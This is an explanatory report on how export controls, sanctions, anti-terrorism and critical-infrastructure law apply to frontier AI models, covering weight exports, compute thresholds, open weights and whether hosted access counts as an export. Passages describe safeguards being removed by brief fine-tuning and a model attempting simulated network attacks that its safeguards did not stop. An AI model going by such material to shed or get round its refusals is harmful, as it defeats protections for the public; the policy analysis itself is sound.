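# Export controls, sanctions, anti-terrorism law and critical-infrastructure law as limits on the misuse of frontier AI

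## What these laws regulate and what a model safeguard can see

Export controls, sanctions, anti-terrorism law and critical-infrastructure law are governments' main legal tools for keeping dangerous technology, money and services away from hostile states and violent groups. All four are older than general-purpose AI models. They matter to the companies that build such models because a model that answers technical questions for customers around the world can pass on information, or perform a service, that these laws restrict. The most exposed companies are frontier developers, which train and offer models that are among the most capable available. Most are American, so US law matters most.

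A frontier developer usually runs its model on its own servers and lets customers reach it through a website or an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers. Its precautions include model-level safeguards, which limit what the model will do or say, and access controls, which limit who can use it. What the laws require depends mostly on who receives something and what that person intends to do with it, whereas a model-level safeguard mostly assesses text. The central difficulty is determining how far an assessment of text can satisfy a legal duty concerning people.

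### The four bodies of law

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge across borders. The United States has two systems, both described in Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025). The State Department controls weapons and related technical data through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls items with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). That act is also the most likely legal basis for the June 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Responsibility for complying with export controls falls first on the exporter, which for a hosted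 model would be the developer. The controls still apply after an item is exported, so a user abroad who sends a controlled item on to another country may also need permission. A third party who finances or forwards the item while knowing of a violation also commits a violation.

Sanctions prohibit dealings with particular people, organisations, governments and territories. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers dozens of sanctions programmes, most of them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), the rules bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches. They therefore bind an American developer but generally not a foreign user, although it is still illegal for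 a foreign user to cause a US person to violate sanctions.

Anti-terrorism law makes it a crime to help terrorists. The central US offence is material support, which covers money, goods, services, training and expert advice. One federal statute covers support that the giver knows or intends will be used for certain violent crimes. Another covers knowingly supporting an organisation that the Secretary of State has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. The Justice Department prosecutes, and victims can sue for damages. These statutes can reach the user who plans an attack, the acquaintance who pays for the account, and the company that supplies the service, provided each has the required knowledge.

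Critical-infrastructure law protects essential systems such as power grids, pipelines, hospitals and water supplies. Its regulations require operators to secure their systems and report serious incidents, and a different agency supervises each sector. Its criminal side is chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which the Justice Department uses to prosecute people who break into or damage computers. The regulations apply to the operator, who is a third party to any conversation with a model, and the criminal statutes apply to the attacker. A developer whose model advised the attacker is ordinarily neither, so this body of law applies to the developer least directly.

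### The facts on which a duty turns

Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* (text of 13 May 2026), an exporter's obligations depend on five things: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. Sanctions also depend on who owns the recipient. All of these laws also have some rule about what the provider knew.

An "item" under the EAR can be a physical commodity, software or technology. Technology means information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item, and the definition that BIS applied in August 2026 covers it in any form, including speech, drawings and formulae. To find out whether an item needs a licence, the exporter first looks for it on the Commerce Control List. A control list is a catalogue of items that the government restricts, and each entry on this one has a number and one or more reasons for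 control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter then turns to a chart of countries. An X where the destination meets the reason for control means that the export needs a licence, unless one of the standing exceptions applies. A licence is the agency's permission to go ahead. An item that is subject to the EAR but appears nowhere on the list falls into a residual class called EAR99. It often needs no licence, but the rules on embargoed countries and on forbidden users and uses still apply to it. The State Department's counterpart, eCFR's *§ 121.1 The United States Munitions List*, arranges weapons by category, starting with firearms. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

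The legal meaning of "export" covers much more than shipping goods abroad. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood on 17 August 2026, defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Sending an item covered by the EAR from one foreign country to another is a re-export. A deemed export happens without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, the rules treat this as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This kind of "release" includes visual inspection as well as a spoken or written exchange. Under the ITAR, the State Department also treats disclosing technical data to a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States, as the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*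 explains.

Sanctions law restricts dealings according to who the recipient is. A blocked person is a person or organisation with whom US persons may not deal, usually because OFAC has put the name on its main list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is also blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more, even if the company itself is not listed. If one blocked person holds 30 percent of a firm and another holds 25, OFAC adds the holdings and the firm is blocked. OFAC's *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026) explains that the UK's sanctions office generally does not add different people's stakes together. Those two holdings would therefore not be enough for the UK to treat the firm as sanctioned. However, the UK does treat a company as sanctioned if a sanctioned person controls it, for instance through the right to appoint most of the board, while OFAC's rule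 considers only ownership.

Purpose matters most where weapons are involved. The EAR forbid knowingly exporting an item to a prohibited end use. A separate rule in BIS's *General Prohibitions* (text of 15 April 2026) bars US persons from performing, without a licence, a service that they know will support missile development in certain listed countries, even if they export no controlled item.

Under the EAR, to "know" something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and the government may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A developer therefore gains little by choosing not to look. Sanctions law goes further and applies strict liability, which requires neither knowledge nor intent, so OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that had no reason to know it was serving a blocked person. The maximum penalty for each IEEPA violation was $377,700 as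 of 15 January 2025. The UK has also applied strict liability to breaches since 15 June 2022. OFAC counts a good compliance programme in a company's favour when deciding how to respond to a violation, so precautions can reduce the penalty.

### Published information

Export controls generally do not cover information that is already public, a very large gap that the government left on purpose. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in the text of 13 August 2026, unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include a book in an open library, a talk at an open conference and a post on a public website. The ITAR have a parallel exclusion for the public domain, in eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*. The ITAR's definition of technical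 data, in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, also leaves out general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

The EAR's exclusion does not cover some published encryption software, or certain files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer could use directly to make a firearm. The rule against US persons' support for weapons projects also still applies after publication, and BIS tells exporters of public technology to check that rule before they proceed. An embargo may also restrict exports that export controls allow. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns researchers that sending public information to a sanctioned country may still require a licence.

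This exclusion is hard for a model safeguard to apply because it depends on the history of a piece of information, which the wording may not reveal. Export controls may not cover a dangerous paragraph that has been in a textbook for decades, but may cover a routine table of tolerances that has never left a company's files.

### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can act at five points, and each gives it different information.

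The earliest is training, when the developer can teach a model to refuse certain requests. The refusals then operate wherever the model runs. There is no customer yet, so training can only teach a general policy about kinds of request, including how to treat what users may later say about themselves.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that score prompts and answers during the conversation and can stop an exchange that looks dangerous. They can focus on one narrow subject, such as missile design, and the developer can update them without retraining the main model. They also make mistakes, blocking some harmless exchanges and missing some dangerous ones. Like the main model, they normally work from the text of the exchange.

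Account checks use the developer's records about the customer, which may include a name, employer, payment card, telephone number and IP address, depending on how much the developer asks for. The developer can compare names with sanctions lists and refuse connections from embargoed places. OFAC describes software screening of this kind as the most common internal control and recommends that organisations also consider location tools suited to their risk.

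In monitoring, staff or automated systems review past activity across many conversations and accounts, which can expose a project that no single prompt would reveal. Monitoring is slower than a classifier, so a user may already have received several answers before anyone notices the pattern. It also has a legal consequence, which the other measures share to a lesser degree. If an analyst finds evidence of a weapons project, the company then has knowledge of it.

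Finally, these controls depend on the security of the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, so a thief avoids the account checks and monitoring and can try to train away the model's refusals. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of these controls by letting anyone download the weights.

An EAR provision on encryption software is a precedent for writing technical precautions, in this case access controls, into law. It lets companies offer certain products for download if they take adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer. These include checking the address of each foreign system that requests the file, to rule out foreign governments, and making the recipient acknowledge that export controls apply. The company has to find out something about who the recipient is, but it does not have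 to assess what the recipient says about a project.

### One request, followed through

Suppose an engineer outside the United States opens an account with an American developer and asks its hosted model why a gyroscope assembly drifts as it warms up and how to redesign one part to prevent this. The engineer does not mention that the part is for a missile's guidance system. Gyroscopes are also used in aircraft, ships and survey equipment, so the question looks ordinary.

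Even the first legal step, classification, depends on facts outside the conversation, which a customer asking about a warm gyroscope has no reason to supply. Entry 7A102 on the Commerce list covers certain gyros and components "specially designed" for them. A component can avoid that label if its maker developed it as a general-purpose product and documents from that time, such as design papers or marketing plans, prove it. Classification can also depend on the missile's range and accuracy. *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the Commerce list, marks an entry on flight management for missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or more as falling under the ITAR, which a different department administers. The 2017 edition of the ITAR (govinfo, 2017) included guidance sets able to achieve an accuracy of 3.33 percent of range or better, which is 10 kilometres at a range of 300 kilometres.

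The table sets out the facts that would decide the case under each body of law, and where a developer could find them.

| Body of law | Fact that matters | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Technical content of the question and answer | Model |
| Export controls | Design history of the part; range and accuracy of the missile | Neither, unless the user volunteers it |
| Export controls | Whether the information is already public | Neither reliably; the model may recognise familiar material |
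| Export controls | Country to which the answer goes | Account system, unless the user disguises the connection |
| Export controls | Final recipient and purpose of the part | Neither, unless the user volunteers it |
| Sanctions | User's name and employer | Account system, if the details are true |
| Sanctions | Owners of the employer | Neither, without outside research |
| Sanctions | Whether the user is in an embargoed territory | Account system, with the same weakness |
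| Anti-terrorism law | Whether the user works for a terrorist organisation or plans an attack | Neither, unless the user volunteers it or a list reveals it |
| Critical-infrastructure law | Whether the user means to attack a protected facility | Neither, unless the user volunteers it |

The table omits what the developer knew because that is a fact about the company. A court or an agency would reconstruct it later from logs, alerts and staff messages. Critical-infrastructure law is barely relevant to this example. It would matter much more if the engineer had asked for help getting into a power station's control system, and the decisive fact would then be whether the station's operator had given permission.

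Whether a developer may lawfully answer the same prompt can depend on who sends it. A student in Ottawa who gets a textbook-level explanation of thermal drift has received nothing that the ITAR count as technical data. If the sender works for the firm that two blocked persons jointly own, serving the account ordinarily violates US sanctions, whatever the question is about, unless an exemption or licence applies. If the sender works on a missile in one of the listed countries and the developer knows it, helping without a licence is unlawful even if everything in the answer is publicly available. A classifier that reads only the exchange would have to treat all three senders alike.

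The text of a prompt is a better guide in some other cases. The EAR's ban on US persons' support for missile projects depends on a list of countries, but the equivalent ban for chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide. Under the second ban, the user's location does not matter, and a prompt that openly asks for help making such a weapon contains most of the information a developer needs to refuse it.

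## Export controls on model weights

Model weights fit export law better than anything else a frontier developer produces. Weights are a file that someone can copy to a drive, send to a data centre abroad or steal. When the developer itself sends the file, it knows the destination and recipient beforehand, without having to interpret any prompts. By contrast, the legal status of a hosted model's answer may depend on facts that nobody mentions in the conversation.

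The file is also small compared with the effort of making it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a few consumer hard drives. Training a model of that size takes a large cluster of specialised chips. A government that keeps such chips from a rival has a reason to guard the weights too, because with a copy the rival could skip the training.

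Since 2016 the EAR have not counted a transfer of unclassified technology or software as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a set standard and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A developer can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland without exporting them to Ireland. But if the sender passes on the decryption key knowing that it will release controlled technology, the EAR require the same permission as for the technology itself.

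### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The United States has written one general rule that named model weights, but never enforced it. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It dealt mostly with chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Mince (2025) explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* that the entry covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

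By default, sending such weights to anyone, anywhere, required a licence. An exception let companies with headquarters in the United States or in 18 allied and partner countries, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, send weights abroad without one, except to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. If the weights went outside the allied group, the data centre holding them had to meet strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff vetting and supply-chain independence, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. An American company could therefore have placed weights in a Brazilian data centre that met these standards without a licence, but a Brazilian company would have needed one to hold the same weights.

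The rule's "foreign direct product" provision also extended US control to certain weights trained abroad if the training used advanced chips made with American technology or equipment. According to Caixin Global (2025), BIS exempted open-weight models because it considered their economic and social benefits greater than the threat they posed.

None of these tests concerned how a model behaved, so model-level safeguards would have done nothing to satisfy the rule. Exporting the weights of a model that refused every dangerous request required the same permission as exporting those of a model that refused none. This makes sense because the recipient can alter the weights.

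The rule's main requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. In April, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw it, arguing that it burdened American companies and would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. Its defenders answered that strict controls preserved America's lead in computing power and kept advanced models from adversaries. In May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and promised a simpler replacement.

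The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the 2025 rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced it. The new document is an interim final rule, effective on 19 November 2026, so it has legal force while the agency collects comments. Most of it concerns chips, including those in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It withdraws the 2025 controls on weights without adding an equivalent.

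### The powers that remain

Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR. Without an entry of their own, most fall into the residual class EAR99 and need a licence only for embargoed destinations and for forbidden users and uses.

BIS can also restore a specific control quickly. Since 2012 the EAR have included a temporary category, 0Y521 (0D521 for software and 0E521 for technology), for items that are not yet on the list but give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that the government wants to control for foreign-policy reasons. These items need a licence for every destination except Canada. The classification lasts a year unless BIS extends it, which gives the government time to seek a permanent control, preferably one that its allies also adopt. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to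 recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. It could also use it for model weights, and define them by what the model can do instead of by the size of the training run.

ECRA directs the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security, so that it can place lasting controls on them. Several agencies take part, and the public can comment. The government can instead send an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that a named export now needs a licence. The letter requires no new entry on the control list, and competitors may never see it.

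The government showed in June 2026 that it could restrict access to models without 4E091. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had given developers a threshold and a list of countries to plan around.

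### China's draft of October 2026

China has proposed a published list of the kind the United States abandoned. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry jointly issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

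The criteria for models are in an attachment to the announcement. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the magazine Nanfengchuang, the core technology of a large model becomes restricted if it meets any one of these tests:

- training used at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities place it in the global top ten.

A model of any size can also be controlled because of its training data. Exports of a model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would be restricted, and exports of one trained on "core data" would be prohibited. The draft also controls some technology based on its use, prohibiting exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricting exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI.

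The proposed control would not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. Developers would still have to file for a new open-source release. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview carried by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, the ministry's spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the exports that would qualify for automatic licensing, with clearance more or less on filing. Under the EAR, a company that wants to publish its weights generally needs no permission and does not have to tell anyone first.

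The spokesperson also said that hosting a model counts as an export if restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is therefore an export, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Offering the model through an API, an app, a website or a software subscription is not an export of the model's technology. The spokesperson said the same of lightweight deployment on a user's own device. This is harder to reconcile with that test, because a model running on a phone abroad has its weights on the phone. The ministry may regard such reduced versions as too weak to matter.

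An interim reporting duty, lighter than the licensing that would follow, has applied since the day of the announcement. Before exporting any listed technology, a company must register the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control, and any other case the ministry specifies. It also covers exports under way but incomplete on 16 October. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

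The provision on foreign control has a recent precedent. Manus, an AI agent company that began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. 荣 describes the case as an important reason for the new controls.

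By 23 October the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. This suggests registration was quick in the first week, although the source is defending the policy. The comment period closed on 15 November. There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December 2026, and the registration duty continues until one takes effect.

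### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) defines export broadly enough to cover weights. Export includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, or making it available in electronic form to people there. A company in Paris that gives a customer in Brazil a link to download weights is exporting them. Whether it needs permission depends mainly on Annex I, the EU's common control list. The revision that took effect in November 2025 added items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, but no entry for the weights of general-purpose models.

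An item outside the annex can still need authorisation because of its intended use, for instance if the exporter knows it is for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Member states may also add national controls for public security reasons. The annex generally excludes technology and software in the public domain, so adding model weights to it would probably not cover open-weight models unless legislators also changed that exclusion.

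Technical assistance is a separate category that covers advice, training and other technical services, including those a provider gives by telephone or online. Assistance that relates to a listed item can need authorisation if the provider knows that the item is for weapons of mass destruction or the authorities have warned the provider of this. For example, if a European engineer helps a foreign laboratory adapt a model to design listed missile parts, the help could need authorisation even though the weights do not.

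Great Britain applies its own version of the EU's earlier regulation, together with the Export Control Order 2008, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. British rules also cover electronic transfers of listed software and technology. Even a transfer between two people inside the UK can need a licence if the sender knows that someone will use the technology abroad for a weapon of mass destruction.

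Neither system has a general equivalent of the American deemed export. If an engineer from a non-EU country works permanently in Paris and opens a listed file there, the EU does not treat this as an export to the engineer's home country. The nearest EU provision covers technical assistance to residents of non-EU countries who are in the EU temporarily.

### Foreign employees and technology control plans

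In the United States, the deemed-export rule applies to a developer's own employees, including engineers on temporary work visas, but not to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. When employers petition for several kinds of work visa, including the widely used H-1B, they must certify whether they need an export licence to release technology to the worker.

The deemed-export rule is hard to apply to model weights because it excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights resemble object code in that someone who looks at the numbers learns almost nothing from them. The Diffusion Rule avoided this difficulty by listing weights as technology. If BIS instead listed them as software, it would be open to argument whether a foreign colleague's access counted as a deemed export.

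When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it took the position that theoretical access, such as being able to open a file but not opening it, is not a release. But a developer may struggle to prove afterwards that nobody used the access, so companies with controlled technology usually restrict permissions in advance.

Companies set out restrictions on access to controlled technology in a technology control plan, an internal document that identifies the technology, names the people who may use it and describes how the company keeps everyone else out. BIS often makes such a plan a condition of a deemed-export licence. A frontier developer's plan would need to cover the final weights and the copies that engineers save during training, which can be nearly as capable. It would also need rules for administrators, contractors, visitors and employees who travel with a laptop. Many of these measures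 also protect the weights from theft.

Most employers cannot lawfully simplify export compliance by hiring only US citizens. Federal law prohibits them from discriminating by citizenship status against permanent residents and some other workers, and export controls do not give them a general exemption. General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000 in civil penalties after the Justice Department found that its export-compliance process discriminated against non-citizen workers.

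Now that 4E091 is gone, a developer rarely needs a licence to give a foreign employee access to ordinary weights. But the June 2026 directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that already knows which employees are foreign persons, and can separate their access, can more easily obey such an order without stopping work.

### What a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold is attractive because it is easy to administer. The developer can estimate the number before training begins, and no one has to test the model for dangerous abilities. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text) and then by six:

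training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 2 trillion parameters, all of them active on every token, would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts, and the formula then counts only the active ones. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the American threshold. China's parameter test would cover this model, but its compute test would not.

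The larger problem is that developers keep getting more capability out of each operation. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. If 4E091 had been in force throughout 2026, Anthropic could have exported the weights of most of its new models because they were below the threshold. Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

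Lowering the compute threshold would subject more models, many of them harmless, to export controls. The EU's AI Act, a safety law rather than an export control, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that even such a threshold has little effect on smaller models that people download and modify. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing power, so a count of operations would not reveal it.

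China's other two tests are meant to fill the gap. Among the models that 荣 discusses, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 each exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but is in the global top ten. A ranking is at least a direct attempt to measure ability, but it is unstable, because a model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones, without becoming less dangerous. A high overall rank also does not show that a model is good at the tasks that worry a government, such as writing attack software. A threshold works best as a quick first filter for choosing which models officials should test.

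### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the EAR's exclusion for published technology and software covers them, so no threshold matters. This creates a strange incentive, because with 4E091 in force, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Shanghai but not to post them on a public website, where that company and anyone else could download them. Limited sharing does not count as publication, for example when only approved researchers may download the weights and they must keep them confidential.

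Publishing the weights also ends the developer's ability to enforce safeguards. The model keeps its trained refusals, but they are easy to remove. Gomes cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove them in minutes.

The best recent evidence on what this means for security is a July 2026 test of Kimi K3, described by Woodward and Rogoyski. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the test jointly. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them completed the attack six or seven times in ten. In a separate test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so in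 about 20. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

These results support the case for controlling publication. An open-weight model could already break into a weakly defended network some of the time, and a developer that discovers such an ability after release cannot withdraw the file. The results also show that in July 2026 the most capable closed models still had abilities that no open-weight model had, so publishing the weights of one would have given attackers new abilities.

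One argument for the exemption is that it benefits countries that cannot train a frontier model. Gomes notes that most countries cannot, and that only 39 host public cloud regions. Downloadable weights let governments and companies in these countries run and adapt a model locally without sending data to a foreign provider. After the June 2026 withdrawal, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge for countries that might lose access to American models. Another argument is that an American ban would be futile if Chinese developers publish comparable weights, because it would mainly deprive American developers of users.

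Gomes adds that restriction may drive users towards unsupervised suppliers, citing chip smuggling as part of the evidence, including a network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia processors. Smuggling shows that determined buyers can evade a control on hardware, but it is weaker evidence about weights, which a developer can decline to publish. Gomes also argues that closed models share the vulnerability, because researchers removed the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own customisation service for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could inspect the training examples customers submit to such a service, or shut it down, while a developer that publishes weights can do neither once people have downloaded them.

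The futility argument is strong for a model no better than those already available, but much weaker for one well ahead of them. That suggests a narrower exemption, under which a developer whose model clearly exceeded every open-weight model would have to test it for specific dangerous abilities before publishing it. Such a rule would bind only the few leading developers, and it would need agreement between Washington and Beijing to last. The United States was not moving in that direction in August 2026. Officials told leading AI companies that the government's new cybersecurity review of frontier models covered only closed models for the time being, according to IT之家's *消息称美国前沿人工智能模型网络安全审查机制暂不涉及开放权重模型* (2026).

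China may be the first to restrict the open release of model weights. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cautioned that the consensus for openness might be less durable than they believed. The October draft keeps open release easy, but it would require a filing before each new release of a restricted model, which would give the ministry a chance to object before the weights are public.

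## Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export

When a customer in Toronto sends a prompt to a model hosted in Virginia, the developer's server computes an answer and sends it back, while the weights stay in Virginia. Sending the weights to Toronto would clearly be an export, but it is unsettled whether letting the customer use the model remotely is an export of anything.

BIS's licensing power mostly covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items, so if access to a model is none of these, the agency has little control over it. If access is an export, developers would still need few licences at first, since most unpublished weights are EAR99. But BIS could then require a licence for access whenever it chose, through a new list entry or an is-informed letter. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models rested on the assumption that BIS has this power. According to *Commerce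 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Commerce had not previously treated access to a model as an export. Under China's draft catalogue, API access is not an export.

### What "release" requires

The ordinary definition of export applies to the customer in Toronto, so an export occurs only if the developer sends an item out of the United States. The developer sends only the model's answer, which does not contain the weights. The answer may itself contain controlled information, but that is a separate question.

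When a Canadian student uses the same model from Boston, nothing leaves the country, so only the deemed-export rule could apply. That rule requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Under the EAR, inspecting an item, having a conversation or sharing a document releases technology only if it reveals that technology.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, draws on BIS's 2016 explanation of these definitions. BIS wrote that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. A visitor who walks past a jet engine, for example, has not learned how to build one. The essay argues that a person using a hosted model learns even less about how it works, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. It calls treating such use as a release "a considerable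 stretch".

In 2016, BIS took the position that potential access is not a release. This protects a company whose foreign employee could open a controlled file but never does. A developer with foreign API customers has a stronger case that it has not released its model's weights, since those customers cannot open the weights file through the API.

The exclusion of object code from deemed exports supports the same conclusion, because a customer who can only send inputs to a program on someone else's server receives less than a foreign colleague who is given the whole program in machine-readable form. However, the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code abroad is an ordinary export of software. The exclusion therefore helps the developer with the student in Boston, but for the customer in Toronto the developer has to rely on the argument that it has sent no software.

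### BIS's opinions on cloud computing

Long before it considered AI models, BIS addressed the remote use of computers in advisory opinions, which are written replies to questions about how the rules apply to particular facts. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service is not subject to the EAR. The provider sells the use of a machine that does not move. In 2011 BIS used similar reasoning to conclude that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who might come across its customers' data, because the company was not the exporter of that data. BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014.

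The opinions also covered software. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS did not consider it an export when a company let people abroad use software hosted on a US server, provided that they could not download the software and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

A hosted model usually meets these conditions. The customer downloads no weights and receives no key that would unlock a copy. If the developer also supplies a program to install, such as a coding assistant, it exports that program but not the model behind it. The condition on controlled technology is harder to guarantee, because a model composes a new answer each time and might include such technology in it. The opinions therefore support a developer's right to offer access without a licence, but they do not clear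 every answer in advance.

The government could argue that a frontier model differs from the services BIS was considering in 2009. A customer who rents a server supplies the program and the expertise, whereas a model contributes knowledge the customer may lack. This distinction is fair for rented machines but weaker for hosted software, because an engineering program also contains its maker's expertise, and BIS still did not treat remote use of such programs as an export.

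Companies have widely relied on the opinions, and Mayer Brown noted on 30 June 2026 that all three were still on the BIS website. But they are not regulations, and BIS can withdraw them. They also never gave providers complete protection. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, points to 2025 guidance in which BIS warned that providing access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if it might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries.

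### Copying a model through its answers

The best argument for treating access as a release is that a customer can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way. The Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that this risk makes access equivalent to release.

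The essay replies by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of object code. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code, which is machine-readable, to something like the original source code. This is slow and difficult, but everyone in the industry knows it is possible. The EAR nevertheless exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if handing over a program is not a release just because someone could laboriously extract its source code, it is hard to see why giving access to a model should be one just because someone could distill it.

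The developer's case is in one respect stronger than the comparison suggests. Reverse engineering recovers a program's design, while distillation leaves the original weights secret and produces different ones that imitate some of the model's behaviour. But a government that wants to deny a rival certain abilities has little reason to care whether the rival's copy uses the same weights. It could also reply that BIS chose to exclude object code and has never made the same choice for hosted models.

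Even if the distillation argument is correct, it does not justify requiring a licence for every user. Distillation takes systematic, large-scale querying, often across many accounts. A customer who asks a few hundred questions about tax law has copied almost nothing. The argument would better support a rule against bulk extraction, which a developer could enforce on customers of every nationality by limiting the number of queries and monitoring for suspicious patterns.

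The argument also creates a problem for the government over published technology. Harvard Law Review suggests that the EAR's exclusion for published software might cover a widely available model. This is doubtful on the ordinary view of access, because the public can use the model but cannot obtain the weights. But if answers convey the model's technology, a developer that sells them to anyone with a payment card comes closer to publishing it. The government could respond that developers' terms of service commonly forbid using answers to train competing models. The exclusion requires that the public be free to pass the material on, so it might not apply to answers restricted in this way.

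### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question by giving BIS explicit power over remote access. OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services, but they rest on IEEPA, which covers a wide range of transactions, while the EAR rest on ECRA, which is mostly about moving items.

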